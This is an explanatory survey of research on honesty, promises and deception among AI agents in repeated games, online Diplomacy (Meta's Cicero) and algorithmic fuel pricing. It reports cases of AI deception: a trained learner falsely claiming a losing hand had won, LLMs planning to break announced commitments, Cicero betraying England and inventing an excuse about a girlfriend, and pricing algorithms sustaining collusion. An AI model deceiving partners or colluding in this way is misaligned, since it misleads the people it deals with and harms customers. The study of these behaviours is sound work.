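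Cao and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was that their agents couldn't remember earlier negotiations. In repeated games, a partner could punish an agent whose actions didn't match its words. But *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), another survey, describes a later study in which cheap talk also failed between selfish agents in social dilemmas that unfold over many moves. So repeated contact may not be enough if the agents also have to invent their language.

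Trust-and-Split removes that obstacle because its agents are language models, which already share a language. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on their own payoff honestly told each other their hands but didn't cooperate, and each asked for all the coins. Honesty probably survived training because it didn't lower their payoffs, since neither agent was going to give up coins in response.

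When the partner did respond to messages, the same kind of training produced misleading messages. The learner that exploited GPT-OSS-120B sometimes claimed that its losing hand had won. When it held scissors against GPT-OSS-120B's rock, for example, it would write that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model, accepted such claims.

These were false statements about the rules, so they are not lies in the narrow sense used for S#, which covers only statements about plans. But they show that an agent trained on its own payoff can learn to mislead when its partner lets it profit from doing so. If a player with a losing hand persuades its partner to give up all the coins, the player gains 10 points that round and the partner loses 100. If the partner retaliated by asking for everything from then on, the deception would leave the player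 worse off, because its average payoff would fall from 50 to 27.5.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment asked for nearly all the coins when they had the winning hand and almost none when they had the losing one. This required accurate information about each other's hands, so their messages must usually have been truthful. But Piche and colleagues judged the agents mainly by their payoffs, so it is unclear how often the agents kept promises about what they would do next.

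### What different rewards produce

The experiments cover three ways of training an agent. A fourth possibility, a penalty for broken commitments, was not part of any of them:

| Reward | Effect on cooperation | Effect on messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff, with the partner treated as fixed** | Mostly defection, though Q-learners cooperated in some games | No use of invented symbols; language models were honest or misleading depending on the partner |
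| **Own payoff, with Advantage Alignment** | Reciprocity in most runs | Accurate enough to share the coins well |
| **Joint payoff** | Near-perfect cooperation with a copy, but easily exploited | Useful messages, even with invented symbols |
| **Own payoff minus a penalty for broken commitments** | Untested | Untested |

Suppose the penalty in the 0-1-3-5 game takes more than 2 points from an agent whenever it proposes cooperation and then defects. An agent that has proposed cooperation would then score higher by cooperating, even in a single round and whatever its partner does. But an agent can avoid the penalty by saying nothing and defecting. Training would therefore favor silence, unless partners cooperated only with agents that had proposed cooperation. In that case an agent would get 3 points by proposing cooperation and keeping its word, and only 1 by staying silent and defecting.

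Such a penalty would also punish some honest changes of plan, for example when an agent sincerely proposes cooperation but defects after reading a threat from its partner.

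## Language models that make promises in repeated games

A general-purpose language model can play a repeated game without any training for it. A researcher describes the payoffs in a prompt (the text the model responds to) and asks the model to choose an option. After each round, the researcher adds the result to the prompt and asks again. The network doesn't change during the game, so the model can learn about its partner only from the prompt.

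### One defection against GPT-4

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play ten-round games with each other and with simple programs. The prompt included the number of rounds. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0.

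One of the simple programs defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then never again. The totals compare with forgiveness like this:

| What GPT-4 does after the first round | GPT-4's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| **Defects in every round (its actual play)** | 90 | 10 |
| **Cooperates in every round** | 72 | 82 |

GPT-4 earned 18 extra points by never cooperating again after its partner defected, while its partner earned 72 fewer. GPT-4 gained only because this partner never retaliated. Defecting in every round is also the equilibrium when both players know which round is last. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have defected for that reason, though, since two copies of it cooperated in all ten rounds. It also didn't change its play in the last round. Its behavior looks more like permanent punishment, which means cooperating until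 the partner defects once and defecting from then on.

Adding a sentence to the prompt could change this. GPT-4 went back to cooperating when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, but it defected in every round when they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. They get 10 and 7 if both choose football, 7 and 10 if both choose ballet, and nothing if they choose differently. Each player's maximin value is about 4.1. Mutual cooperation here means taking turns, because the players then average 8.5 each and the product of their gains over their maximin values is about 19, compared with 17 if they always choose football.

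GPT-4 failed to take turns with a partner that alternated between the two activities. It kept choosing the activity that gave it more points, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of 85. When asked to predict the partner's choices, it did so correctly from round 5, so it could recognise the pattern. Akata and colleagues then had it make a prediction before every choice, and it began taking turns from round 5. The same technique improved coordination when GPT-4 played people. S# doesn't need this step because it lists alternating plans before the game begins.

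### Tournaments and later models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments with models somewhat newer than GPT-4 (2023), including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and, in the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku. In most of the tournaments, the models played against ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that earned more than average had more copies in the next phase.

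The payoffs were 0, 1, 3 and 5, and the models knew the chance that the game would end after each round. In most tournaments this chance was 10% or 25%, low enough for permanent punishment to sustain cooperation, but in one it was 75%, which was too high.

The models were almost never eliminated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Gemini exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors, while Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after either player defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these styles "strategic fingerprints". But they ran each set of conditions only once, and a company's next model may play differently.

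More recent models seem to take the last round into account more than GPT-4 did. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) analyzes 320 games played by four models. In games with a known last round, the models' private notes often contained reasoning backward from that round to the conclusion that cooperation should break down.

Researchers can misinterpret cooperation if the prompt doesn't tell the models which round is last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15 of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompts didn't tell the models when the game would end, and cooperation can be an equilibrium in such a game. The first version of the paper compared the results with a theory that predicts defection in every round when players know which round is last. The revised version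 withdraws that comparison.

### Messages make play steadier

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of messages in 19,200 two-player games of ten rounds. They used four small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In half the games, each player sent one sentence before every round. The models weren't told how many rounds there would be.

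Without messages, players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, or nearly six times a game. With messages, they did so 18.9% of the time, or fewer than two times a game. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated also rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

When players could not send messages, much of their switching between actions had no strategic purpose. More than nine in ten Qwen players changed their action every round, even in Harmony, a game in which cooperating earns more points whatever the partner does. Most of the Qwen pairs that alternated in Harmony did so in step, averaging 2.5 points each when they could have had 5. The Q-learners that Kasberger and colleagues trained often fell into a similar cycle of mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

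The content of the messages seems to matter, at least for two of the models. Lorè and colleagues removed a component of Qwen's and Falcon's internal calculations that distinguishes messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones. The players then switched actions more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the researchers measured whether players repeated their actions, not whether the actions matched their messages, so the steadier play isn't evidence of honesty.

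Messages also don't explain all of the cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compares ten-round games with different kinds of messages. Cooperation rose and fell in a similar pattern with and without natural-language messages, and the paper attributes much of the models' behavior to the structure of the games.

### How often models break their word

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured broken commitments directly, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each game had five players and lasted ten rounds. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, read all the announcements and then chose what to do.

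The same model could be honest in one game and break nearly every commitment in another:

| Model | Game with a low rate of broken commitments | Game with a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

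In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so a player gains little by misleading the others about its effort. The Diner's Dilemma is a Prisoner's Dilemma for five people who split a restaurant bill. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gets 3 points, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. If only one player orders the expensive dish, that player gets 6.8 and the other four get 1.8 each.

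A high rate of broken commitments doesn't always mean exploitation. When GPT-5.2 players played only each other, they announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 points each. Llama players broke their commitments just as often when playing each other, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points because their actions were almost perfectly cooperative.

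The share of commitments that models broke also changed during play. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every commitment in the first round, only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90% throughout the same game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must accept a loss or all of them lose heavily, GPT-5.2's share rose from 10% to more than 30% within five rounds.

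When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. Within four rounds, both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. They became honest by changing their announcements, and their payoff stayed at 2 points throughout. Crandall and colleagues left out this way of becoming honest when they estimated how well honest people would have done.

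Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it. A single Llama player among four Claude players averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude players averaged 2.62. The gap lasted for all ten rounds. S# would have started ignoring such partners.

With five players, ordering the expensive dish to punish one cheat also hurts the three who kept their word. Promises may be easier to enforce between two players, where retaliation hurts only the one who broke the promise. The same models might therefore break promises less often with a single partner than they did in these games.

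### Payoffs and permission

Models break commitments more readily when doing so doesn't hurt the group. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on single-round versions of the same six games. The prompt told each model what it and the other players had supposedly announced, then asked for its real action. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

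When a model could gain by breaking its commitment without harming the group as a whole, it did so 72.9% of the time. The rate was 38.4% when breaking the commitment would benefit the model but harm the group. These broken commitments aren't lies in the sense used here, because the researchers wrote the announcements and the models didn't choose them. But they show that an announcement by itself only weakly influences what the models do next.

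*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents' actions matched their declarations less often when the agents had permission to lie. In its sustainability game, agents declare whether they will attack another player on the next turn, and whom. Their actions failed to match 44% of their declarations without permission to lie and 65% with it. Most of the increase came from agents that announced one target and attacked another. Some mismatches could be honest changes of plan, because the declarations were about the following turn.

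Lying more doesn't necessarily help the liar. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models made competing bids. GPT-5's bids were more deceptive when the prompt explicitly allowed deception, but this permission didn't raise the models' win rates in single-turn bidding.

### Written plans as evidence of intention

In Shi and colleagues' repeated games, models' private plans can be used to distinguish lies from sincere promises that a model later breaks, provided that the written plans match what the model really intends. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama had already planned to break more than 96% of the commitments they broke. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5% of those it broke. It had mostly planned to do what it announced, but changed its action after reading the other announcements.

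The single-round study seems to suggest the opposite. Its researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken commitments. For most of the models, more than half of the explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

The prompts help reconcile the two results. In the repeated games, the prompt asked each model two separate questions, what it planned to do and what it would say in public. That wording suggests that the answers may differ. In the single-round games, the prompt asked for an action and a brief explanation, so a model had little reason to discuss its announcement. A model that doesn't mention a promise may have ignored it or may still have taken it into account.

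A plan can also influence the action it appears to predict. In the repeated games, the prompt for the final choice included the model's private plan, so a model that had written "I'll announce cheap but choose expensive" may have followed the plan because it was in the prompt. Researchers could test this by rerunning the final step with the plan removed or replaced by a cooperative one. If the model still ordered the expensive dish, the written plan would not have caused the broken promise.

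A model's written reasons can explain its choices poorly even when they mention the right facts. Payne and Alloui-Cros quote a Gemini model that defected against a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives a defection 10% of the time. The model wrote that it should favor short-term points because the game had a 25% chance of ending after each round. But against that strategy, a 25% chance is just low enough for steady cooperation to earn more. Gemini didn't know which strategy it faced, so defecting may have been reasonable, but the 25% chance alone doesn't justify it.

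Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 such explanations and concluded that the reasoning helps determine the models' decisions. It probably does in many cases, since a model generates its action after its reasoning and can draw on that text. But these explanations are much weaker evidence than researchers can get by inspecting S#'s plan.

### Training a model to mislead less

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce deception with reinforcement learning. In their main task, one model plays a house seller who tries, in conversation, to persuade another model to come to a showing. The seller knows the house's five features, such as whether it has a garage.

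They scored deception by its effect on the buyer's beliefs, which another language model estimated before and after the conversation:

(final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of the seller's messages

For example, if the house has no garage but two messages raise the buyer's estimate of the chance that it has one from 50% to 90%, the score is 0.4/2 = 0.2. The score is zero if the seller avoids the subject and negative if it admits that there is no garage. Telling the truth therefore scores better than silence, which would not be the case with a simple penalty for broken commitments.

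Across four tasks, this measure agreed with people's ratings of deceptiveness better than four alternatives did, with a correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.58 to 0.74. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the house task in several ways. They rescaled the deception scores to run from 0 to 1:

| Version of the model | Task success | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| **Before further training** | 0.52 | 0.42 |
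| **Standard instruction-tuned version** | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| **Trained on a filtered set of dialogues** | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| **Reinforcement learning for task success** | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| **Reinforcement learning against deception** | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper reports the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction. Abdulhai and colleagues say it came without a significant loss in task performance, but task success fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which seems too large to dismiss.

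Honesty may not have caused the drop, since the version trained only for task success also scored 0.40. That version used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison isn't exact. Training on filtered dialogues barely reduced task success and halved the deception score, so it may be the better choice for many uses.

Prompting models to be truthful worked less reliably. On the house task, the prompt worsened the score of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B from 0.67 to 0.75, but improved Gemma 2 27B's from 0.48 to 0.33.

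The house task differs from a repeated game in two ways. The seller makes claims about a house whose features are fixed, while a promise concerns an action the speaker still controls. If researchers trained a player to keep its partner's beliefs about its next action accurate, the player could do so by keeping its promises or by announcing that it will defect. The buyer also trusts the seller and can't retaliate later, so the experiment doesn't show how the training would work with a partner who punishes lies.

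### What connects a message to an action

In S#, one expert produces both the message and the action. In the experiments with language models, the message and the action are separate pieces of generated text:

| | S# | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **What produces the message** | The current expert's state machine | The model's response to one prompt |
| **What produces the action** | The same expert | The model's response to a later prompt |
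| **What connects them** | The expert's plan | Whatever the later prompt repeats, and the model's trained habits |
| **What can make a message false** | A programmer adding a dishonest expert | Nothing has to change |

A language model that usually keeps its promises can still send a false message, because nothing in the model prevents it. Honesty has to come from training, which makes lies less likely, or from a program around the model that enforces it. Such a program could have the model choose an action first, allow only messages consistent with that action, and then carry it out. Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, does part of this by basing its messages on planned moves.

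Enforcing commitments by making a model choose its action before it reads its partner's message means it can't protect itself when the partner announces a defection. In the 0-1-3-5 game, a model that had committed to cooperate would get 0 points that round instead of 1. Letting the model change its action after reading the message would protect it but would also let it break its commitments again.

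Language models can also make promises they are unable to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes these from promises that an agent could keep but doesn't. A model might promise to take turns for the rest of a game even though later prompts will contain only the last few rounds, not the promise. The promise is unreliable from the start, whatever the model does later. S# makes fewer promises of this kind because its proposals come from strategies it can carry out.

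### Familiar games and changes of wording

The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned from its training data how people expect the game to go. Lorè and colleagues left the games' names out of their prompts, but a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 is still easy to recognise.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization can't explain their results, because the models faced random players, uncertain endings and each other. These conditions rule out copying a known sequence of moves, but the models often worked out which classic strategy they were facing, and knowing the literature would help with that. The models' success is better evidence that they can apply what they have read than that they can handle an unfamiliar game.

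The wording of the prompt also sometimes affects how models play. GPT-4 remained unforgiving under most of Akata and colleagues' changes to the option labels, the payoff units and the story around the game. Lorè and colleagues found larger differences. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of their 96 combinations of model, game and story, but less steady in five, all with stories that presented the game as a social or team interaction. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), models did better in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when the prompt was in English and when they didn't know the number of rounds.

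Both studies by Shi and colleagues prompted the models to make a strategic decision "to maximize your outcome". When breaking a promise would improve a model's outcome, that is close to an instruction to break it. Models might break far fewer promises if the prompt also asked them to keep their word, and comparing the two prompts would help separate the models' own tendencies from the effect of the instruction.

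## Play outside the laboratory: online Diplomacy and fuel prices

Cicero, a program from Meta, played the board game Diplomacy in an online league from August to October 2022. Its opponents had joined to play Diplomacy, and Meta told them only after the research ended that one player was a program.

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for supply centers, the territories that decide who wins. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit in an attack, so much of the negotiation is about who will support whom. As in the S# studies, players don't have to do what they said they would. But territory in Diplomacy is limited, so when two players cooperate, a third often loses.

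### How Cicero ties its messages to its moves

Cicero combines a planner that chooses moves with a language model that writes messages. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained the language model on about 40,000 games between people. Because people lie in Diplomacy, their final orders don't always reveal what a message meant. The researchers therefore trained a second model on exchanges that seemed truthful and used it to label each message with an "intent", the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient. The language model learned to write messages that fit a given intent.

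In a real game, the intent comes from the planner, which predicts what the other players will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's best response. The language model then writes a message to fit the move Cicero plans to make that turn. S# also bases its messages on its plan, but its programmers wrote them in advance. Because Cicero writes its own, they can fail to match the plan. When experts checked its messages in 126 situations, 93% were consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that saw neither the plan nor the board. A filter removed messages that seemed to contradict the plan, and caught 65% of them in a test.

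Another filter estimated how the other players would react to each message and dropped messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. S# has no such filter. Cicero's filter let it keep quiet about an attack, which could mislead the victim without a false statement. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert who worked with Meta, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero usually answered honestly when asked directly about its plans.

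Cicero's messages are also less closely tied to its plans for later turns. Its planner chose intended moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitates people supplied those for later turns. A promise about next year therefore reflects what a person might do in Cicero's position, and the planner may later choose something else.

### True when sent, broken by the end of the turn

Over 40 games in the league, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Mike Lewis, a member of the team, wrote that it would never intentionally backstab an ally.

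Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, looked through records of the games and disagreed. They found several broken promises:

- As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep their forces out of an area between them, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
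- Again as France, it decided with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England it would help defend the North Sea, and then reported to Germany that England believed this.

Some broken promises could have been honest when Cicero made them. It recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, which happened 292 times in an average game, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. In this invented example, Cicero is France:

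| Event | Cicero's plan for its fleet | What it has told England |
|---|---|---|
| **Cicero plans its turn** | Move to the Atlantic | Nothing |
| **Cicero writes to England** | Move to the Atlantic | "I'll stay out of the Channel." |
| **Germany offers to help attack England** | Move to the Channel | "I'll stay out of the Channel." |
| **The turn ends** | Moves to the Channel | "I'll stay out of the Channel." |

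The message matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it, so it wasn't a lie, but Cicero later broke its commitment. S# can also break a commitment without lying, but it changes its plans less often because it keeps each expert for several rounds.

Little in Cicero's planner holds it to its word. For its final move, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 ln *τ*(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is the action's estimated value and *τ*(*a*) is the estimated probability that a person would choose it after the same conversations. Suppose 90% of people would keep a certain promise and 1% would make a particular attack instead. Keeping the promise then gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. If *u* is a share of the final score, Cicero will attack whenever it expects to gain more than about 1.4 percentage points. Cicero also didn't model how its messages might affect its relationships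 later in the game, so the planner could easily underestimate the cost of losing an ally's trust.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had arranged the attack with Germany before it reassured England. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Cicero's plan could technically have changed between messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception, since the victim is misled either way.

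The two sides are partly using different definitions. Meta's claim is about what Cicero plans when it sends a message, whereas Park and colleagues count as deception any systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. A log of Cicero's intents would show whether it lied to England in Meta's narrower sense. The order of the messages makes a lie seem likely but doesn't prove it.

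Cicero's honesty mechanism also covers only statements about moves. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, another player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The answer was false, but it didn't contradict any planned move.

### Did Cicero break its word more often than people?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, counted broken commitments in 24 new games. This time, the human players knew that at least one opponent was a program. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places and won 20 of the games. A program extracted the promised moves from each message and compared them with the sender's final orders:

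| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cicero to a person** | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| **Cicero to Cicero** | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| **Person to Cicero** | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| **Person to person** | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Cicero's rates are lower partly because it sent more messages, about 205 per game for each place it filled, compared with 107 for each person. The number of broken commitments per player per game was almost the same, at 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

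The detector was also unreliable. Only about half of the cases it flagged were broken commitments, and it missed 29% of those it should have found. It looked for specific moves, so it couldn't catch a player who agreed to a general alliance and then betrayed it. Some of the worst betrayals in Diplomacy are probably of that kind.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was much harsher in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, saying that Cicero's messages did not reflect what it was doing. This seems too strong, given the few broken commitments in his own study and the earlier expert ratings.

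People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as suspected lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also reported lying to Cicero more often, with 273 deliberate lies to it and 45 to other people, or about 5% and 2% of the messages they sent to each. The higher rate of lying to Cicero is consistent with the earlier finding that people break promises to computers more easily than promises to people.

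Whether honesty helped Cicero win is less clear. Goff told Vice that it performed better when it didn't lie, but the article gives no figures. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a copy about 0.2 supply centers, which could easily have been chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centers. Messages may matter more in games with people, but Cicero's victories are not good evidence that honesty is an advantage.

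### Agents that punish broken agreements

Simulations can test more directly what happens to players who break their word. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave Diplomacy programs a way to make formal agreements about the next turn, such as agreeing to peace or to an exact set of moves. To find good agreements, a program simulated what might happen under each one and looked for the Nash bargaining solution.

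Programs that made agreements and always kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that couldn't communicate. But they were easy to exploit. A "Conditional Deviator" made the same agreements, assumed its partner would keep them, and then chose whichever move was best for itself. It won two to three times as often as the programs that kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses. One was to stop making agreements with any player that had broken one. This reduced the deviators' advantage, but punishing them worked better. After a player broke an agreement, a "Sanctioning Agent" spent the rest of the game maximising its own chance of winning minus the offender's chance. Suppose it can choose between these two moves:

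| Move | Its own chance of winning | The offender's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for itself** | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| **Punish** | 17% | 8% | 9 points |

The Sanctioning Agent chooses to punish, losing 3 percentage points itself while the offender loses 7. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, they won much more often than Conditional Deviators.

The researchers then let a deviator learn when to break an agreement, so it could wait until the immediate gain was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate. Against six Sanctioning Agents, the best version kept between 99.7% and 99.8% of its agreements. When the programs negotiated peace agreements, it broke its first one around turn 82, in games that lasted 101 turns on average. It won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, although it may already have been ahead in many of them.

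This is a milder form of the last-round problem from the theory of repeated games. Nobody knows exactly when a game of Diplomacy will end, but a player can see when its opponents can no longer punish it. The result also shows why a low rate of broken commitments is weak evidence of honesty. The learned deviator broke only two or three agreements in a thousand, yet it looked for chances to betray its partners throughout the game. Cicero's few broken commitments could likewise include betrayals that mattered a lot.

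Punishment didn't completely remove the incentive to cheat. The learned deviator still won 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents. Agents that kept learning might also stop punishing, because it hurts their own chances of winning. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not fully stable.

### When customers pay for cooperation

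Unlike the victims of an agreement in Diplomacy, customers usually cannot look for allies when sellers cooperate to keep prices high.

Suppose two fuel stations sell 10,000 liters a day between them. Drivers buy from the cheaper station and split evenly if the prices are the same. Each station can add either 12 cents or 8 cents a liter to its costs, which gives these daily profits in dollars:

| | Rival adds 12 cents | Rival adds 8 cents |
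|---|---|---|
| **Add 12 cents** | 600, 600 | 0, 800 |
| **Add 8 cents** | 800, 0 | 400, 400 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means both stations charge the higher price. Each earns $200 a day more than if they competed, and drivers pay the whole $400. The Nash bargaining solution doesn't include this loss because drivers aren't players in the game.

Two fuel stations that kept prices high for years would be perfectly loyal by the standards of the S# studies. If they never sent messages, they would also tell no lies and break no commitments. Honest messages could make things worse for drivers, because each station would be more likely to believe the other's promise to keep prices high. Two copies of S# running these stations could propose the higher price to each other, keep their word and punish any price cut, which competition authorities would call a cartel.

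Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, the method that often failed to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to cooperation. The result held when the researchers changed the number of sellers, gave them different costs or demand, or added uncertainty.

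The fuel example suggests how a learner could come to punish its rival without aiming to deter it. If the rival has just cut its price and is likely to keep it low, staying at the higher price earns nothing and matching the cut earns $400, so the learner's estimates come to favor matching. For the rival, a cut followed by two days of low prices earns 800 + 400 + 400 = $1,600, compared with $1,800 for three days at the higher price, so its estimates come to favor keeping the higher price.

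### Fuel stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for signs of this in the German fuel market. Pricing software became widely available to stations there in 2017, but the researchers had no record of which stations used it. They searched each station's prices for a sudden, lasting change in patterns that suggest automated pricing, and treated the date of that change as the date of adoption. Most of the changes came around the time the software became available.

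Comparing stations before and after adoption could mislead, because a station might buy software just when its local market is changing for other reasons. Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions at the stations' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. Because those decisions affect many stations at once, they are less likely to depend on conditions around any one station. The results could still be wrong if headquarters introduced other changes along with the software.

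Margins, the difference between a station's prices and its costs, rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 draft, margins rose only if both adopted:

| Local market | Did margins rise? |
|---|---|
| **One station, which adopts** | No |
| **Two stations, one adopts** | No |
| **Two stations, both adopt** | Yes |

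The pattern points to weaker competition between stations that both use software. If the software had only helped stations predict demand or manage costs, a station without competitors and the only adopter in a two-station market should have benefited too. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the same researchers, write in a shorter article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, that adoption "may have softened competition".

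The stations' programs might have learned to punish price cuts, as the simulated sellers did. But a simple rule to match every cut immediately would also discourage cuts, without any learning. Under that rule, a station in the fuel example that cut its price would earn $400 instead of $800 on the first day. Clark and Ershov also note that stations might coordinate through a shared software supplier. In that case, the cooperation might come from the supplier's design or from people at the companies.

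In a simulation, researchers can force one seller to cut its price and watch how the others respond, and they can inspect what each seller has learned. They can do neither with price records alone. Higher margins also look the same whether station owners wanted to avoid competition or just bought software that promised more profit. To tell these motives apart, investigators would need the programs, the data they shared and the companies' communications with the supplier.
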